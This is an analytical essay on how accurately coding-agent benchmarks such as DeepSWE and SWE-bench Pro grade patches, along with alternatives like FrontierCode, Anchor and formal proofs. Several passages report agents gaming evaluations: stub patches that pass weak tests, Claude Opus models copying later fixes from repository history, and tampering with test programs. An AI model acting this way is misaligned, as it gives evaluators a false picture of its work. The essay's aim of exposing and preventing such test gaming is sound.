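The argument depends heavily on how precise the description is. If the description is vague, tests that check only what it states will accept almost anything, and tests that check more will be unfair. Benchmark makers who follow the argument have to write the description as carefully as the tests.

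### What "exhaustive" can mean

A test suite that meets the fourth step can't be literally exhaustive, though it is sometimes called that. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. Wang and colleagues begin their study of SWE-bench by observing that testing is rarely exhaustive.

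A more useful definition is relative to the task. A suite is exhaustive for a task if it meets two conditions:

- For every behaviour that the description states, and every existing behaviour that the change might plausibly break, some test fails when the behaviour is missing.
- Every requirement in the tests comes from the description or from the existing program.

In the earlier notation, the first condition removes wrong patches from G, the set of patches that the tests accept, and the second keeps every patch in K, the set of correct patches, inside G. No practical suite can guarantee that G equals K, because there are too many possible inputs to test, and a patch could store the right answers for the tested inputs and return wrong answers for the rest.

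The February example shows how much this leaves to the test author's judgement. Even if the description spelled out the whole Gregorian rule, patch A, which handles 1900 as a special case, would still pass one test for each kind of year. To catch it, the test author has to suspect that someone might fix only the year in the bug report, and a list of stated behaviours won't suggest that.

### How DeepSWE writes its tasks

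DeepSWE, which the startup Datacurve released in May 2026, is the most discussed attempt to apply the argument to whole repositories. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. According to Epoch AI, each task has a hand-written verifier that checks what the program does without requiring a particular implementation.

In *DeepSWE*, a talk by one of the company's engineers, Shi (2026) says that software engineers write the tasks on a platform where they compete with one another. Many are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write about. Some tasks start from an open issue, but the engineers write a new reference solution and never merge it into the project, so when the benchmark came out, no model could have seen the answers in training.

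The tasks are also much larger than those in SWE-bench Pro:

| Average per task | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
| Lines in the reference solution | 120 | 668 |
| Files in the reference solution | 5 | 7 |

Datacurve's documentation for *DeepSWE* states that the verifier accepts any solution with correct observable behaviour, whatever its internal names or structure. The grader never uses the reference patch, which is included to help reviewers check the task. According to the commentary *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026), reviewers also check that each verifier accepts more than one approach to the task. Before a task is final, agents attempt it, a language model looks for cases that the verifier might misjudge, and a person corrects them.

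The write-up of Shi's talk illustrates the approach with `runHook`, a function that runs code the user supplies. The task is to support both ordinary code and asynchronous code, which finishes some time after it starts. One test supplies ordinary code and checks that it ran. The other supplies code that waits 10 milliseconds before recording a result, and checks that the result is there when `runHook` finishes. Neither test refers to a helper function, so an agent can organise the code in any way.

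These tests catch a common mistake. Claude models often implemented one of two parallel behaviours and forgot the other, and a patch that ignored asynchronous code would fail the second test. But the following patch, invented here, would pass both:

```
async function runHook(hook) {
    hook();
    await sleep(20);
}
```

The patch waits a fixed 20 milliseconds, so it finishes too early whenever the user's code takes longer. A third test with a longer delay would catch this patch. A test for what happens when the user's code raises an error is harder to justify. If the description doesn't mention errors, several designs are reasonable, and a test that requires one of them would be too strict.

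DeepSWE's short descriptions make this problem worse. Its reference solutions contain about 31 lines of code for every 100 characters of description, compared with 2.6 in SWE-bench Pro. Short descriptions are closer to how people delegate work, but they leave far more for the agent to decide. A test author must either leave those decisions unchecked or risk penalising a sensible choice.

### Datacurve's comparison with SWE-bench Pro

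Datacurve tried to measure whether its tests grade more accurately than tests from pull requests. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten configurations of agents attempt each task three times, which makes 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then read the record of each trial and the patch, and judged whether the patch solved the task. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports how often the judge and the verifier disagreed:

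| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted, judge found the patch wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Verifier rejected, judge found the patch correct | 24% | 1.1% |
| All disagreements | about 32% | 1.4% |

A summary by Datacurve gives 8% and 25% for SWE-bench Pro, which also makes about a third.

Accounts of the audit often misreport these percentages. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* states that the verifier rejected 24% of correct solutions, and VentureBeat's wording is similar. If 24% were a share of the correct patches and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. But the overall rate is about 32%, which is their sum, so both must be shares of all trials.

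The chance that a correct patch fails is therefore higher than 24%. How much higher depends on the share of trials that the verifier accepted, which the published accounts of the audit don't give. The table shows what the SWE-bench Pro figures would imply at three possible values:

| Trials accepted by the verifier | Correct patches rejected (b) | Wrong patches accepted (a) | Accepted patches that are wrong |
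|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 37% | 25% | 17% |
| 60% | 32% | 35% | 14% |

In all three cases, the verifier would reject at least three in ten correct patches. Scores on SWE-bench Pro would be an average of 15.5 points too low, because false rejections outnumber false acceptances by that much.

In one false rejection, the pull request had restructured a private helper function, `parseRpmQfLine`, while the agent put the same logic directly where the program needed it. The task description never mentioned the helper, but the tests referred to it by name, so they would not compile with the agent's patch.

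Some agents passed weak tests by writing a stub, a placeholder with the right name but without the required behavior, and the useless Flipt cache would pass in the same way.

Agents also passed by copying the answer. SWE-bench Pro's environments contained each repository's full history, including the developers' later fix. In more than 12% of the trials that the judge reviewed for each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent looked up that fix and pasted it in. These trials made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's.

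These trials would account for at least 2.4 of the 8.5 points if each model was one of the ten configurations and the judge counted the trials as wrongly accepted even though the copied code is correct. DeepSWE doesn't have this problem because its solutions were never in the repositories.

### How far to trust the comparison

The 900 trials are weaker evidence than 900 independent trials would be, because all 30 trials of a task use the same tests. If seven of the 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks had tests that rejected every correct patch, and every patch was correct, those seven would produce a rate of about 23%. Treating the sample as 30 independent tasks gives the 24% a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The gap between 32% and 1.4% is too large to be sampling error, but the exact rates are uncertain.

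Datacurve, whose business is training data for the kind of work DeepSWE tests, was also assessing its own product. VentureBeat points out that the company has a commercial interest in the result. Datacurve published its tasks and trial records, so outsiders can repeat the analysis, but *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* notes that nobody has independently calibrated the judge. The write-up of Shi's talk adds that Datacurve's later technical report describes the results as disagreements between verifier and judge, which is more accurate than calling them error rates.

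Using the same judge for both benchmarks doesn't fully solve this. Datacurve had already used trial runs and a language model to find and correct DeepSWE's questionable verdicts before release. SWE-bench Pro's tests had no comparable preparation against these agents. If that model and the judge tend to catch and miss the same things, the low disagreement on DeepSWE partly results from how Datacurve prepared it.

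The finding about SWE-bench Pro has good outside support. OpenAI's audit and the near-perfect scores after Dan and colleagues' repairs are both consistent with tests that reject many correct solutions.

The near-zero rate of false acceptance on DeepSWE has fared much worse. Yao and colleagues regraded accepted patches from both benchmarks with TestJack, and their scores before and after can be converted into the same units as Datacurve's figures:

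| Wrongly accepted patches, as a share of all trials | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve's judge | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| TestJack | 15.0% | 19.9% |

The two methods rank the benchmarks differently by how often they accept wrong patches, and on DeepSWE their estimates differ by a factor of more than 60. Some of the difference may be because different agents produced the patches. TestJack may also have rejected some correct patches, but it provides a failing test for every rejection, while Datacurve's judge gave only a verdict.

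TestJack's result shows that tests written by hand from a description, even with expert authors and several rounds of review, can leave a large share of wrong patches undetected. It doesn't show that DeepSWE's tests are worse for the amount of code they check. A 668-line solution has more places to go wrong than a 120-line one, so a suite of the same quality would miss more.

### Four answers that failed their own tests

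Within days of the release, Kim (2026) ran a simpler check in an outside audit, *Auditing DeepSWE*, applying each reference solution and running that task's verifier on it. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 solutions failed on the first attempt. Kim suspected a shared cause and found that the audit's own setup lacked a component the grading program needs.

After that repair, four reference solutions (3.5%) still failed, and failed again when Kim ran each one alone. The cause could be a faulty task, a flaky test, or a software library that had changed since Datacurve built the environment. Kim leaves the diagnosis to the maintainers.

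SWE-bench's filter makes this check automatically. The makers of hand-written tests have to run it themselves, and repeat it as the environment ages.

Two weeks later, the company announced a revision in Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). The 113 tasks stayed the same, but much of the grading around them changed:

- The agent commits its work, and the grader applies that patch in a fresh environment. An agent can no longer pass by tampering with the test program.
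- The test report lists every required test by name. A test that never ran now shows up as missing.
- The agent can't see any commits later than the starting point. Datacurve also searched the original projects for similar features and found none as of 5 June.
- Datacurve fixed changed dependencies and removed flaky tests in some tasks.

The last change matches two of Kim's possible causes, though the announcement doesn't name the tasks involved.

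Ten configurations were run on both versions. Most scores moved by less than four points, but GPT-5.5 at medium effort rose by 6.0 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 9.1, from 28% to 37%. Although some of this is ordinary variation between runs, a nine-point rise on unchanged tasks suggests that the environment and the scripts around the tests can matter as much as the tests.

### HumanEval's tests were hand-written too

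Years before DeepSWE, people wrote HumanEval's tests specifically to grade programs that did not exist yet. If writing tests for this purpose were enough to make them reliable, HumanEval should have been an easy case, because its tasks were short functions with a description of what each should do.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), from the EvalPlus project, examined how well HumanEval's tests worked. HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average, mostly with simple inputs. The first version of the paper, from May 2023, reports adding 81 times as many. Across 14 language models, the added tests lowered the pass rate by 15.1% on average, and by at least 13% for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

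One problem is to return the sorted elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. A small set of numbers often happens to come out in order, so the function passed the original tests. An added input exposed the fault, and the pass rate on that problem fell by 28.5%.

Liu and colleagues produced the extra tests in four steps:

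1. They wrote down conditions that a valid input must meet, for instance that an index lies within a certain range.
2. ChatGPT read the reference solution and some existing tests, and suggested difficult inputs.
3. A program altered those inputs according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and kept the valid ones.
4. Each model's function had to give the same output as the reference solution on every input.

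The first step protects against overly strict tests. If a description doesn't say what should happen with a negative number, two correct functions may handle it differently, and a test that used a negative number would reject some valid answers. Conditions on valid inputs are fairly easy to write for short functions, but in a large repository they may depend on settings, files and the order of earlier calls.

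Liu and colleagues also wrote their own reference solutions and found bugs in several of HumanEval's. Experts had therefore made mistakes in both the tests and the reference solutions, on problems that take a few lines to solve. This suggests that people should decide what counts as valid and correct, while machines search for inputs the test writers missed. SWE-ABS and PROBE apply machine search to whole repositories.

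### More tests can demand too much

Breadth has the opposite risk, as a dispute over the benchmark ProgramBench shows. An agent gets a command-line program's documentation and can run the program, but can't see its code. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The grading tests are machine-generated, and the main score counts a task as solved only if every test passes. At release, the leading models failed almost every task.

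Critics replied that some tasks were close to impossible. One task is to rebuild seqtk, a tool for handling biological sequences. The tests cover two subcommands missing from the documentation given to the agent, one for finding runs of a repeated letter and one for counting short patterns. An agent can run the original program any number of times, but it has little reason to try a command whose name it has never seen.

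The ProgramBench paper acknowledges the problem. It is fair to argue that the original program is the specification, so a copy without those commands is incomplete, but a benchmark also has to give the agent a reasonable chance of finding out what to build. Much of the work on MirrorCode, a similar benchmark, went into removing unfair programs, and AI systems solve most of its tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the problem worse. Suppose each test has an independent chance ε of requiring something the agent could not have known. A suite of n tests then has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of containing no such test. If ε is 0.001, a suite of 20 tests has a 98% chance of being fair, but a suite of 800 has only a 45% chance. One ProgramBench task has about 800 tests, including 79 that the grader ignores because the original program fails them. In practice, unfair tests tend to cluster, as with the two hidden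 subcommands, so the formula probably overestimates the number of unfair tasks.

Critics have suggested giving important tests more weight than obscure ones, or checking whether other software that relies on the program still works with the copy. ProgramBench also reports tasks as "almost resolved" when at least 95% of the tests pass. Partial scores reduce the effect of a bad test, but they give credit to a program that fails the remaining 5% because of a serious fault.

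DeepSWE's tests are meant to avoid such demands by checking only what the task description states. But Yao and colleagues found about a quarter of the benchmark's descriptions unclear, so the same verifier may be too strict about an ambiguous sentence and too weak about a clear one.

### What hand-written suites cost

The main drawback is the expert time required. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of FrontierCode's 150 tasks, which comes to more than 6,000 hours. By comparison, engineers spent 404 hours reviewing SWE-bench Pro's flagged tasks for V2. Some of the FrontierCode time went into code-quality criteria, so the functional tests alone would have taken less time.

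A small benchmark also gives less precise scores. At a true success rate of 50%, the choice of 113 tasks alone gives a margin of error of about ±9 points, compared with under ±4 for 731 tasks. Datacurve reports 70% ± 4 for Claude Fable 5 and 67% ± 6 for GPT-5.5, but as Epoch AI explains, these margins describe variation between runs of the same tasks. They don't measure how much the scores would change with a different set of 113 tasks. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable, because all agents face the same tasks.

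Less precise scores may still be worth accepting, but only if the new tests are more accurate. If Datacurve's judge is roughly right about SWE-bench Pro, that benchmark's tests shift scores by more than 15 points, and adding tasks with the same faults would make the scores more precise without correcting the error. So far, the outside evidence that DeepSWE's tests are more accurate is mixed.

Hand-written test suites may also be useful for only a short time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index replaced a subset of SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026, then replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October. GPT-5.5 already scored 70% on DeepSWE the day it came out. Publishing the tasks also lets future models train on them. FrontierCode's makers keep their tasks private for this reason, which makes it harder for outsiders to run audits like Kim's.

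Writing tests by hand also affects which tasks a benchmark includes. According to VentureBeat, DeepSWE has few refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. A test of behaviour gives the same result before and after a successful refactoring, so it can't show that the agent did the work.

If the same author writes the description, the solution and the tests, a case the author forgets may be missing from all three, and comparing them will not reveal the gap. Pull-request tests have faults too, but a real user reported the problem, and a second developer usually reviewed the fix.

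FrontierCode has the most direct safeguard against this. Each author has to act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author also has to write a valid solution that differs from the reference. The tests are too weak if the bad solution passes and too strict if the valid one fails. An AI agent looks for further ways to cheat, and researchers solve a random sample of the tasks themselves. Unlike the fail-to-pass filter, these checks run the tests on patches that resemble what agents might submit.

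Lu and colleagues credit this process with an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe the figure inconsistently. In their announcement, they first present it as a lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's, and later as a reduction in both false positives and false negatives. Like Datacurve's comparison, the figure comes from the benchmark's own makers.

When a solution uses unexpected names, FrontierCode has a language model edit the tests, or the code around them, to fit the agent's design before the tests run. This could allow a patch like the one that left out `parseRpmQfLine` to pass. But the grade then depends on the model changing only the names, and the loosening experiment by Aggarwal and Hu showed how easily such edits can let wrong patches pass.

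Terminal-Bench's purpose-built tests have also needed corrections. Version 4.1 of the benchmark, a set of 66 command-line tasks, corrects verifiers that had rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis moved to this version in November 2026.

### Generating the task and the test from one source

A different remedy is to stop writing the description and the tests separately. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) call it "artifact drift" when a task's instruction, environment, reference solution and verifier describe slightly different tasks. They cite τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, a result the fail-to-pass filter would have ruled out.

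Anchor generates all four parts from a single specification. An expert describes a business process, such as ordering supplies to fill customers' orders by a deadline. An engineer writes it as a constraint program, which lists the quantities to decide, the rules they must obey and a cost to minimise. For each choice of numbers, a solver either rejects the task as infeasible or finds a solution and proves no other costs less. The software then writes the instruction, sets up the company's records, stores the solution and builds the verifier.

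The verifier checks the final state of the records, so the agent can get there by any sequence of steps. Suppose two customers each order ten units, the warehouse holds five, and two suppliers offer the rest on equal terms. The agent can buy from either supplier and give the warehouse's five units to either customer. The verifier accepts every outcome that obeys the rules and reaches the lowest cost.

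Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to build ERP-Bench, which has 300 tasks in the business software Odoo. They checked that on every task, doing nothing scored zero and the stored solution earned full marks, which are the same two guarantees that a fail-to-pass test provides. They also added a check that most coding tasks can't have. If an agent obeys all the rules and still beats the proven lowest cost, either the specification or the verifier must be wrong.

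The approach is cheap in expert time compared with writing each task separately:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reported human time | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | 150 | more than 6,000 hours | more than 40 hours |
| TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) | 175 | about 3,000 hours | about 17 hours |
| ERP-Bench | 300 | 40 hours | 8 minutes |

The comparison makes ERP-Bench look better than it should. Its 40 hours cover interviews with ten practitioners and their review of the tasks, but apparently not the engineering work on the generator. The 300 tasks are also based on only 29 patterns, so they vary less than 300 separately written tasks would.

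A shared specification ensures that the instruction and the verifier agree, provided the software translates both correctly, but both can still be wrong. If an expert forgets a rule about late deliveries, the instruction will omit it, the verifier won't check it, and every consistency test will still pass. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that somebody still has to validate the specification independently. An error in the specification can affect every task of its type, although correcting it once repairs them all.

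Most changes to a code repository would be hard to generate this way, because a request for a clearer error message or a new plotting option has no formula comparable to the quantities, limits and price in a purchasing decision. Coding benchmarks could still use the idea on a smaller scale by keeping one list of requirements and deriving both the task description and the tests from it.

### Proofs instead of tests

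With formal verification, nobody has to choose test inputs. The author writes the requirements as a mathematical specification, the agent supplies a program with a proof that it meets them, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. A valid proof covers every input, including all 2¹²⁸ pairs, which are too many for any test suite to try. Liu and colleagues call this the ideal way to check code from language models, though in 2023 they considered a verifier for arbitrary problems too hard to build.

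In the February example, the specification could be the full Gregorian leap-year rule. Neither patch A nor patch B meets it, so neither can be proved correct, even if nobody thinks to test the years 2000 and 2100.

The result depends entirely on the specification. If the specification required only that the function return 28 or 29, the original faulty function would meet it, and a proof of that would be valid. Similarly, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. Such mistakes are the formal equivalent of weak tests. A specification can also be too strict, for instance if it requires results in a particular order when the task allows any order.

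Someone also has to decide what the user wanted, because a proof checker can't determine whether a bug report about 1900 is a request for the whole rule. For a web framework or a plotting library, the author would also have to formally describe much existing behaviour that the project has never written down.

Benchmarks for Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, show that experts get specifications wrong even for small programs. Two prominent ones, DafnySynthesis and CloverBench, together contain only 215 simple examples because writing specifications takes so much skilled work. One review found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in DafnySynthesis were wrong, and another found errors or ambiguities in a further 18%.
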